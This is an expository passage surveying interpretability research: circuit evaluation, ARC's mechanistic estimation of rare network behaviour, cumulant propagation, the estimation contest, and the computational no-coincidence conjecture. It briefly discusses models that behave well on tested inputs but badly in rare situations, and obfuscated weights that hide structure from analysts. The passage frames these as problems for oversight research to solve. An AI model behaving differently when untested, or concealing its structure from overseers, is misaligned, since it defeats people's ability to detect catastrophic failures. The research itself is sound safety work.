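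Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The hand-built circuits gave the expected results, which is a useful check on the tests. The circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

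In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that how faithful a circuit appears depends heavily on details such as whether researchers replace the missing components with zeros, averages or values from another sentence. Researchers therefore need to treat a circuit and the random subgraphs they compare it with in exactly the same way. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and co-workers searched very small networks exhaustively and found many different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly. Each would beat random subgraphs, so that comparison can't distinguish between them. Barez and colleagues still list evaluation as an open problem in their 2026 survey of the field.

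Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs also doesn't account for the search that found the circuit. Testing the circuit on new sentences is enough to show that its components reproduce the behaviour. But researchers often want to conclude that training organised the network into a compact mechanism. For that, they need to know how compact a circuit the same search would find in a network without such a mechanism.

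This matters more when the components of a circuit are smaller. Choosing 26 of 144 heads supplies at most about 95 bits of information, while choosing 1,000 of 32,000 connections can supply about 6,400. Work on lottery tickets has shown that a good enough choice of connections can make even a random network perform a task. Researchers should therefore also run any search that optimises such a choice on re-randomised copies of the model, with the same sentences and size limit. If the search finds circuits in those copies that do the task about as well, the mechanism it found in the trained model may be a product of the search.

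## Estimating average and rare behaviour from the weights

Probes, SAEs and circuits partially describe a network, and researchers often disagree about how to score these descriptions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has chosen a goal that is easier to score. It wants an algorithm that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over some distribution of inputs, without assuming that a few test runs are representative. Anyone can check the estimate by running the network on billions of inputs. ARC can already make good estimates for wide random networks, and it hopes to extend the method to trained ones.

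The main motivation for estimating behaviour from the weights is rare failures. Suppose a checker flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, and we would need about that many random inputs to see one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses this example to show how much knowing a network's structure helps. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results.

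### The matching sampling principle

If we average the outputs of N random runs of a network, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate, deduced from the weights, can always be at least this accurate for the same amount of computation. For some networks the estimator will need advice, meaning extra information about the network's structure.

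Write M(c, x) for the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that specifies the question. According to the conjecture, every architecture has an estimator G that works for all weights θ, given suitable advice π that is at most a constant factor longer than θ. For every tolerance ε, G should take no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error should satisfy

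E_c[ ( G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ].

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of 1/ε² random samples, averaged over contexts.

Without a context, the advice could just contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. A randomly chosen context prevents this, because the advice would have to contain the answers to far too many questions. According to a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, however, if someone picks a specific question that takes n bits to state, the estimator may need another n bits of advice. This could matter for safety, because people deliberately choose to ask whether a model will cause a catastrophe.

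The advice can be empty for random networks. In this average-case form of the principle, G receives only the weights, and its squared error, averaged over random draws of the weights, has to match that of sampling.

The estimator needs advice about a trained network, so ARC's "train and explain" form of the principle pairs every training algorithm with an explaining algorithm. Both start from the same random seed and may use about the same amount of computation. As the training algorithm produces the weights, the explaining algorithm tracks the process and produces the advice. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over seeds. If this works, explaining a network takes about as much computation as training it, which ARC would consider well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

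ARC hopes to do far better than sampling on structured networks, but the principle only requires matching sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit. Suppose the output depends only on the first ten bits of the input, and the 1,024 possible outputs are effectively coin flips. If there is only time to check 512 of them, the best mechanistic estimate of the average uses those 512 and assumes that half of the rest are ones. Its expected squared error is a quarter of that from 512 random samples, which is not a dramatic improvement.

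The conjecture is very broad. Wu and colleagues point out that it implies we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and each network's strengths and weaknesses.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimate must follow from the network's structure and must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n input bits suggests an average output of 0, and we then run the network on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because we know the output for only those 100 inputs and have no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others.

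ARC does not let an estimator infer a model's behaviour from samples, because a capable model might behave well on every input that people test but badly in some unusual situation. The rule seems perverse for estimating an ordinary average. It also applies to individual neurons and anything else calculated from the model, so an estimator may not infer from samples that two neurons are correlated.

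A mechanistic estimate can still use random choices. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of estimating whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We can pick m numbers at random and add 1 to a sum for each even case and subtract 1 for each odd one. Dividing the sum by m gives the usual sampling estimate, while dividing it by 2³⁰ gives a mechanistic one, because the numbers we didn't pick keep an estimate of zero.

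Even in ARC's own work, it is unclear which methods count as mechanistic. For networks with smooth activation functions, Wu and colleagues approximate an integral by evaluating a one-dimensional function at 100 fixed points, and they concede that this is arguably not mechanistic. The full principle is therefore not yet a precise mathematical conjecture, but we can test an estimator by comparing its accuracy with that of sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

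### Passing a distribution through the network

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues published in May 2026 is a form of cumulant propagation, a method that ARC introduced in 2022. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates cumulants of the activations, such as means and covariances, one layer at a time. It never runs the network on an individual input.

Let the inputs be n independent standard Gaussians. A first-layer unit with incoming weights w then has a Gaussian pre-activation with mean zero and variance |w|². After ReLU, the unit's activation has a mean of |w|/√(2π), or about 0.40 |w|, as in the earlier two-neuron example, and a variance of

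|w|² · ( 1/2 − 1/(2π) ) ≈ 0.34 |w|².

If another unit has weights v, the covariance of the two activations is approximately w·v/4. Each ReLU is on half the time, so on average it passes on half of any small fluctuation that the units share. The largest omitted term is proportional to the squared correlation between the pre-activations. In a random network 256 units wide, that correlation is typically about 1/16, so the omitted term is about 2% of the one we keep.

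The next layer multiplies the activations by its weight matrix W. If mⱼ is the mean of activation j, the mean pre-activation of unit i is exactly

μᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ mⱼ,

and we can calculate the covariances of the pre-activations from those of the activations in a similar way. The pre-activations are no longer exactly Gaussian, but in a wide random network they are close. The simplest versions of the algorithm therefore pretend that each one is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its mean after ReLU is then

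μ · G(μ/σ) + σ · g(μ/σ),

where g is the density of a standard Gaussian and G is the probability that such a variable lies below a given value. The algorithm repeats these steps up to the output.

With the standard initialisation, first-layer activations have a mean of about 0.56. In the second layer, each unit's mean pre-activation μ varies around zero across units with a standard deviation of about 0.8, while the standard deviation σ of a unit's pre-activation over inputs is about 1.17. A unit with μ = 0.8 has a mean activation of 0.97, and one with μ = −0.8 has a mean activation of 0.17. A theory that averages over the weights gives the same estimate for both units, but multiplying the first-layer means by W gives the correct μ for each.

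More accurate versions also track third and fourth cumulants. They calculate the effect of a matrix multiplication on these cumulants exactly, and use a series of Hermite polynomials for the nonlinearity. Cumulants that involve several different units shrink as the network gets wider, so the series needs only a few terms for them, but the variance of a single unit does not shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate single-unit quantities separately, using one-dimensional integrals. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

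At width n there are n³ third cumulants, or about 17 million when n is 256. Wu and colleagues write them as combinations of smaller tables with about n² entries instead of storing each one separately. This makes the algorithm n times faster without changing its result.

The table shows how the error and the amount of computation grow with the width n at a fixed depth, ignoring constant factors.

| Highest cumulant tracked | Squared error | Computation | Computation for sampling with the same error |
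|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| Second | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| Third | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| Fourth | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

### How much better than sampling

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time n/ε², where n is the width. Sampling takes n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n. The result holds when ε² is at most about 1/n² and does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. For some targets, the advantage is greater than the theorem guarantees (see the last two rows of the table).

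The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, although Wu and colleagues expect to extend it to others. They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using 17 billion random inputs to find the true average outputs. The best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth cumulants did worse than sampling.

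These figures count arithmetic operations. The advantage was smaller in running time, and often disappeared, because Wu and colleagues had not optimised their code.

Each layer adds to the approximation's error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest cumulant order tracked. Sampling error, however, doesn't grow with depth.

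In 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd opened a contest for better methods of estimating the average outputs of random networks. A contestant's post, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, compares a sampling-free method with sampling that uses the same amount of compute. The table shows the method's error divided by that of sampling, so values below 1 favour the method. Each value is a median over many random networks.

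| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

The contest's first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, on which this contestant's method did about as well as plain sampling. Better sampling schemes beat both. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes an improved cumulant method whose error was about eight times that of a sampling scheme that spreads its test inputs very evenly. The best first-phase methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive, and accepted entries until 17 October 2026.

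The switch had a large effect. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described an entry based on third cumulants that beat sampling about 200-fold on a score combining error and computation. Claude wrote all of the entry's code under the contestant's direction. Wu and colleagues' third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation. The entry stayed within the limit partly by compressing the contributions from earlier layers. It roughly halved its error by estimating fourth cumulants from the covariances, with one constant per layer.

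The contestant fitted those constants to eight random networks from the contest. The constants describe that random ensemble, and we have no reason to expect the same values in trained networks. Progress on the contest could therefore make the methods more specialised to random weights, unless the improvements also help the methods handle structure.

### Rare events

To test their algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if a unit's pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The unit's average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. The networks had a width of 256 and four hidden layers, including the one with the threshold. Tracking third cumulants took about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs.

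With 5,695 inputs, sampling can't reliably estimate probabilities well below 1 in 5,695. The estimate is usually zero, and if the event occurs once, the estimate is far too high. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695, or about two in a million. It remained the best method tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower. For still rarer events, no method was much better than always estimating zero.

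Wu and colleagues also estimated only the mean and variance of the last pre-activation from samples, and used a Gaussian with those values to calculate the probability. This worked better than counting threshold crossings, but a small departure from a Gaussian has a large effect on tail probabilities. With a skewness of 0.1 (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation), a first-order correction roughly doubles the probability of exceeding the mean by four standard deviations. Estimating the third cumulant from the same samples improved the results, and calculating it from the weights improved them further.

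Some of ARC's earlier work on rare outputs did use trained models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk that ARC's Jacob Hilton gave in October 2025, covers experiments on transformers with one to four layers, in which methods that use the model's internals beat naive sampling. Internals can therefore help with trained networks too, but naive sampling is a weak baseline for very rare events, since even always answering zero can beat it. The methods also differ from cumulant propagation. One resembles the Gaussian approach that Wu and colleagues used for comparison, which runs the model on samples and extrapolates, so its success doesn't show that we can estimate a trained network's behaviour from its weights alone.

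### Training a network on the estimate

The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so we can use gradient descent to lower the estimated loss instead of a loss measured on samples. In principle, this could train a model to avoid a dangerous event that occurs in no training example.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a very small problem. They trained a student network with four hidden layers of 8 units each to imitate a random teacher network with four hidden layers of 16 units each. They estimated the average squared difference between the networks' outputs by treating the two as a single larger network and tracking its means and covariances. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using the same amount of computation per step.

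One likely reason is that the student's weights soon stop being random. Wu and colleagues also point to the mechanistic estimate's error, which is systematic rather than random, so repeated steps can push the weights in the same wrong direction. A sampled loss is noisy but correct on average, so its errors can cancel over many steps.

In 2022, Kirsten Fischer and co-workers had already trained small networks in a similar way on tasks such as MNIST, tracking the means and covariances of each class of images separately. So training on such an estimate is possible with real data, at least for small networks and simple tasks. But the experiments did not cover rare events, for which an approximation that uses only means and covariances is least reliable.

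### Why training breaks the method

The Gaussian approximation needs each pre-activation to add up many weakly dependent contributions, and training can make those contributions depend on each other strongly.

For an extreme case, suppose training has turned the incoming weights of every first-layer unit into the same vector u, with length 1. Each unit then computes ReLU(s), where s = u·x is a standard Gaussian. A second-layer unit that averages these activations and has a bias of −2 has pre-activation ReLU(s) − 2. Making the first layer wider doesn't change this, because the activations being averaged are all identical. The table compares the second-layer unit's true mean activation with several approximations.

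| Calculation | Mean of ReLU(ReLU(s) − 2) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0085 |
| Gaussian with the correct mean and variance | 0.0005 |
| Gaussian, with covariances from the w·v/4 formula | 0.0001 |
| Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, corrected for the third cumulant | 0.0046 |

The Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives an answer about 16 times too low. The actual algorithm would do even worse, because the formula w·v/4 assumes weakly correlated units. For identical units, it gives a covariance of 0.25 when the true value is 0.34. Adding the exact third cumulant to the Gaussian raises the estimate to a little over half of the true value. In a random network, the third cumulant of a pre-activation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but here it doesn't shrink at all.

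The same approximation can be accurate for common behaviour. If we change the bias to −0.5, the true mean activation is 0.198, and the Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives 0.186, which is only 6% too low. A method could therefore pass a test on a trained network's average output and still fail badly on the rare events ARC wants it for.

Real layers are less uniform than this, but even a single gradient step can add a component that makes all units respond to one shared direction, as in the spike described earlier. This has the same effect, but weaker.

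The theorem doesn't help either, because it bounds the squared error only on average over random weights. As with other guarantees about random networks, the average over a selected fraction p of them can be up to 1/p times the original bound. Trained weights would almost never occur by chance, so p is tiny and the bound is useless for them.

ARC doesn't claim otherwise. In its announcement of the contest, ARC describes good estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

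### Advice from the training run

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan with a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the existing algorithm handles part of the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice after each gradient step, so that an estimator that worked before the step still works after it.

The advice could be a list of the higher-order cumulants that have become important. A layer of width 1,000 has about 10¹² fourth cumulants, so tracking them all is impractical, but training may have made only a few of them large.

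In the example with the shared direction, knowing the vector u would be enough to get the exact answer of 0.0085, because we can then treat s as a single Gaussian variable and integrate over its values. For a layer made up of a random matrix plus one learned direction, we could similarly treat the learned direction exactly and use the Gaussian approximation for the rest.

This is a simple case of what Wu and colleagues call a "structure versus randomness" approach, after an idea the mathematician Terence Tao described in 2007. They would divide the weights into a structured part, which training selected to give a low loss, and a random part, to which the existing methods might still apply.

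Knowing the structure doesn't necessarily make the calculation easy. If 20 learned directions interact and we use ten values for each, a simple grid has 10²⁰ points. So the estimator would also need an efficient way to combine many pieces of structure. And the structure of a language model may be more complicated than a short list of directions.

ARC's more general proposal is to describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. A uniformly random string of bits is long, but calling it "a random string" captures everything important about it. Similarly, the advice might describe all the regularities in the weights and treat the rest as random. This would turn a question about one unusual network into a question about a typical network from an unusual distribution, making the network's reference class part of the explanation.

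But a description of the weights may not be the right one for predicting behaviour. ARC gives the example of a model that first applies a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The model's behaviour would then depend on the function's output, and we might need a short description of that output instead of the weights. ARC says the proposal probably doesn't work quite as stated.

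### Why ARC wants to watch training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a reason from cryptography to think that finding the advice by studying the finished network can be impossible. Most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were obfuscated this way, analysing them alone would not reveal the network's structure. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training adds it.

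The estimator doesn't have to check that the advice is true, partly because some facts about training have no short proof. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. The explaining algorithm can observe this and report that the network is unusual, but it may be unable to prove this from the network's structure. According to ARC, a version with verifiable advice would have to multiply the estimator's allowed time by the number of weights.

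Without verification, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the explaining algorithm. The "train and explain" principle would guarantee that this algorithm produces good advice on average over training runs. It would not guarantee good advice for the particular model a company is about to release, though a small enough average error would make bad cases rare.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet know how to write down most kinds of structure or how an estimator should use them. It has not found an example with non-trivial structure that it fully understands, and says that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". We would therefore learn more about the plan from a small network whose advice we could calculate completely than from another large improvement on random networks.

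### Training only the second layer

ARC's most concrete work on trained networks is about networks with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer stays random and only the second is trained, so this is regression on random features, but training can combine those features in an unusual way.

Even this is enough to make cumulant propagation fail. Suitable second-layer weights in a sufficiently wide network with tanh hidden units can make the final pre-activation f(x) very close to s³ − 3s, where s is the input along one direction. For a standard Gaussian s, this function has mean 0, variance 6 and third cumulant 0. Its first three cumulants therefore match those of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 6. If the network then applies ReLU to f(x), that Gaussian would give a mean of 0.98, but the true mean after ReLU is only 0.76. The difference comes entirely from the fourth and higher cumulants.

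ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and uses tables of its coefficients, one for each degree, as the advice. In the example, the only important entry would be the one for the third-degree polynomial s³ − 3s. ARC has a formula that expresses every cumulant of f as an infinite sum over ways of combining the tables, and these cumulants give the average output.

If the hidden layer is wider than the number of samples the estimator has to match, the advice has enough room for all the tables the estimator needs. ARC also believes an explaining algorithm could learn these tables alongside stochastic gradient descent. Calculating the infinite sum is harder. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. In 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to find the terms that matter when the hidden layer is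 large but not enormous.

A complete solution would be an advance because it would cover even the worst choice of second-layer weights. But it would not cover training of the first layer, where a network can learn features. ARC lists training both layers, adding depth and using other input distributions among the possible extensions.

### Real inputs and the chances of success

The theorem also assumes that we know the input distribution exactly. For a language model, we have only examples of the text that people might give it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is willing to learn about the inputs from samples, since nobody has optimised the world to fool the estimator, but it wants to analyse the model itself mechanistically. In the simplest case, the inputs are known to be Gaussian with a known variance, and we estimate their mean from examples. We then calculate the model's average output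 from the estimated distribution. ARC has spent little time on harder cases, and a realistic description of human text would itself be a very complicated model.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but thinks the odds are less than even that finding one is not much harder than training the network (*Returning to ARC*). He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically for models trained on real data, and using them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

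## Whether surprising behaviour must have an explanation

ARC's plan requires that trained networks have structure that accounts for their behaviour, and that advice of a reasonable length can describe this structure. ARC's confidence in this comes from mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asked why mathematicians are so sure of some unproved statements. Part of the answer is the no-coincidence principle, which says that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason, though not necessarily a proof.

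Nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every imaginable reason would produce a bias visible in the first million digits, where there is none. However, the number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, and a random number would be this close to a whole number only once or twice in a trillion tries. This happens because e^(π√163) equals a series that starts with the whole number 640,320³ + 744, and all the remaining terms are tiny.

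Gowers applies the principle only to natural statements, and considers a statement less natural the more it depends on particular constants. This makes the principle hard to apply to neural networks, because a statement about a language model contains billions of particular constants. ARC's researchers count possibilities instead. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that if ten bits pick out one of 1,024 statements, and each statement has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it remains very unlikely after we allow for all the places where it could have happened.

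### ARC's conjecture about circuits

In February 2025, the Alignment Research Center published a precise version of the principle, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits that map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings, where reversible means that no two inputs give the same output. An input is a hit if it and its output both end in n zeros. A circuit C has property P if it has no hits.

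According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that receives a circuit C and an advice string, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has P, there is advice of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Suppose n = 10, so the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would be a hit with a chance of 2⁻¹⁰, so we would expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of none at all is

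(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴,

or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. In general it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

Real circuits can have P much more often than this because some have a simple structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the n zeros at the end of the input into n ones. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For circuits of this size, the table compares the chance of having P by luck with the chance of having it through simple structure.

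| | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random permutation has P | 2^(−1,477) | 2^(−1.5 million) |
| Number of possible circuits | 2^(21,300) | 2^(186,000) |
| Chance of drawing a circuit that flips every bit | at least 2^(−15,300) | at least 2^(−122,000) |

With n = 10, we would expect a huge number of the possible circuits to have P by chance, so the property isn't outrageous yet. With n = 20, we wouldn't expect even one to have it by chance. A circuit of that size with P therefore almost certainly has it because of how the circuit is built. The conjecture also requires short advice that an efficient verifier can check.

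The advice doesn't have to prove that the circuit has P. Some circuits leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n bits at random. An input to such a circuit is a hit only if its last n bits are zero both before and after the scrambling, and we expect one hit for each setting of the first n bits. The scrambling is the same for every setting, so the chance of no hits at all is about 1/e, or 37%. The circuits with no hits have no further reason for having P, so the verifier has to accept them just because the first n bits don't change. It then also accepts the other 63%, which don't have P. The conjecture allows this because random circuits almost never leave n bits unchanged.

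### Why the circuits are reversible

ARC's first attempt used the property that a circuit always outputs 1. Deep random circuits tend to compute a constant, and a verifier could also test the property quite well without any advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. Sampling can't settle that, but the circuits still behaved too little like random functions. A reversible circuit can't compute a constant, because each input gives a different output.

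Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish them from random permutations, but they have only proved weaker results. Gowers started this work in 1996 by bounding how many random gates it takes before the outputs on any t inputs look almost as they would under a random permutation. In *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024), Chen, Haah and colleagues showed that about m²t gates are enough on m bits, up to logarithmic factors and as long as t isn't too large. Gay, He and colleagues proved related bounds in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025). Dunbar and Aaronson cite that paper as the reason we know that P is rare.

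The behaviour of pairs of inputs is enough to show why. If every pair behaves as it would under a random permutation, the number of hits has a mean of about 2ⁿ and a variance of at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of no hits is then at most about 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a million for n = 20. This bound is much larger than e^(−2ⁿ), but far below the 1% allowed in the conjecture.

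Chen and colleagues also proved that most random reversible circuits have no equivalent circuit that is much smaller. This fits the idea that a typical random circuit contains no structure for the advice to describe, although a circuit could have some structure and still be impossible to shrink.

### How the conjecture relates to NP and coNP

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. The question of whether an ordinary circuit D ever outputs 1 is in NP, because any input that makes it output 1 is such a proof. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every circuit that never outputs 1, and most complexity theorists believe there is none, which would mean that NP and coNP are different.

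Deciding whether a reversible circuit has P is at least as hard as deciding whether D never outputs 1. ARC shows this by building a reversible circuit C on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When the input ends in n zeros, z starts as all zeros. It stays that way if D(x) = 1, which gives a hit, and becomes all ones if D(x) = 0, which doesn't. So C has P exactly when D never outputs 1, that is, when D is unsatisfiable. The footnote that gives this construction mistakenly has "satisfiable" instead, but the hardness result is correct.

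If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC doesn't believe. Requiring only 99% makes the verifier's task much easier, because it only has to detect some kind of structure that most random circuits lack, rather than determine exactly which circuits have P.

Refuting the conjecture would be a major result in complexity theory. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof that it has P, and a verifier that accepts only such proofs meets both conditions, because P is rare. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle the P versus NP problem (where P is a class of problems, not property P).

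The exact figure of 99% may not matter much. A follow-up post on the Alignment Forum proves that, under an extra assumption, we can replace it with any percentage below 100 if we count only circuits without P. The proof constructs a new verifier that tests both a circuit C and a second circuit derived from it, and requires advice for each. A standard translation makes the second circuit lack P exactly when C is a false positive, meaning that C lacks P but the original verifier accepts it. If C has P, both tests pass. The extra assumption is that at least some fixed fraction of the false positives fail the second test. If that fraction is 10%, repeating the construction 88 times reduces the false positives from 1% to less than one in a million. Each repetition can greatly lengthen the advice and the running time, so the argument does not reach 100%.

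### The version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson state a similar conjecture for random tanh networks, whose outputs on different inputs become nearly independent when the networks are deep and wide enough. The networks have n inputs, n outputs, hidden layers of width n and a depth proportional to log n. The property meant to be rare is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output with all n entries negative. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

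As stated, though, the property isn't rare. For a fixed input, the chance that all n outputs are negative is 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so on average one input per network makes every output negative. If outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input. A verifier that accepts all of these networks can't reject 99% of random networks, so the conjecture fails for an uninteresting reason.

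The conjecture should be easy to repair. ARC's version works because it has many more inputs than patterns to avoid. If we look at only half of the network's outputs, we expect 2^(n/2) hits, and the chance of none is about e^(−2^(n/2)) if the outputs are independent. With n = 40, that is about e^(−1,000,000). We would still have to prove that the remaining dependence between outputs doesn't make the property much more common.

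### From random circuits to trained networks

A trained network is selected, not drawn at random. This doesn't affect the first condition of the conjecture, which covers every circuit with P, however it was found. But it matters a lot for the second condition, which allows the verifier to wrongly accept 1% of random circuits. If selection keeps only one circuit in 100, the circuits it keeps could be exactly the ones the verifier wrongly accepts, and training is far more selective than that.

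Suppose property P were "this model never causes a catastrophe". If the conjecture were true, advice would exist for every safe model, but the verifier might also accept an unsafe model if training happened to give it the right sort of structure. ARC's more recent plan avoids part of this problem by using advice to estimate how often something happens, rather than to accept or reject a model.

A different objection, noted by Dunbar and Aaronson, is that in the worst case someone could obfuscate an AI model. Boaz Barak and co-workers proved in 2001 that no method can hide everything except the inputs and outputs for every program. But under widely accepted assumptions, cryptographers can achieve a weaker form of obfuscation that is almost as troublesome for interpretability. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which one was obfuscated.

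This doesn't refute the conjecture. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has P for an obvious reason. Short advice still exists, since it can consist of the original circuit, the obvious reason and the random numbers used in the obfuscation. The verifier repeats the obfuscation and checks that it produces the same obfuscated circuit. A person who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no feasible way of finding this advice, but the conjecture is only about whether such an explanation exists.

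This is why ARC wants to watch training. But a researcher who left ARC in January 2025 pointed out that a company may want to continue training a model it built years earlier. ARC would then have missed most of the training, and might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

Some of a language model's behaviour also has no explanation inside the model. It continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the reasons for that lie in American politics. The former ARC researcher considered this the most serious obstacle. If an explanation may include "Obama follows Barack" as a brute fact, it isn't obvious why it shouldn't include "the model behaves well when asked to" as one too. Paul Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now wants to explain everything that is pure computation and to accept only facts about the data as given. It would prefer those facts to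 be simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This distinction seems reasonable, but nobody has shown how to draw it in a real language model.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano is much more confident that good explanations exist than that they are easy to find. *Returning to ARC* (August 2026) bases the case for their existence on experience with other computations. Simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to succeed 1% of the time might succeed 99% of the time. In essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it by analysis.

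In support of the second bet, Christiano points out that mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. Christiano calls this a bold hypothesis.

The history of mathematics is better evidence for the first bet than for the second, but it is biased in both cases because mathematicians tend to choose problems that look as if they have an answer. Nobody chose the behaviour of a language model for that reason. The argument for the second bet also extrapolates from searches by people to a very different kind of search.

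Sceptics who commented on ARC's conjecture mostly attacked the first bet. One argued that most true statements about simple programs are true for no reason beyond what running the program would show. ARC answers with the counting rule, under which most of these facts aren't surprising enough to need a reason. For example, a program with arbitrary rules might stop after exactly 100 steps, but plenty of similar programs don't.

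The Hadamard conjecture is a harder case. It says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half the positions. In 2025, the former ARC researcher wrote that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but that people at ARC had failed to find a simple argument for it. ARC would then have to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason it is true. The same researcher put the chance of ARC's ambitious agenda succeeding at about 0%, mostly because so little of it existed yet.

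Christiano puts the plan's overall chance of success at about 10%, close to the 10–20% that people at ARC usually gave at that time. Both sides therefore think the plan will probably fail, but they disagree about whether the remaining chance is worth pursuing. Christiano also thinks there is a significant chance that, if ARC fails, it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

We can already test the second bet on small networks. ARC has published AlgZoo, a collection that includes networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list, one with only 432 weights. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. These tasks involve no facts about the outside world, so the problem of "Barack" and "Obama" can't account for the difficulty.

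### What a proof or a refutation would show

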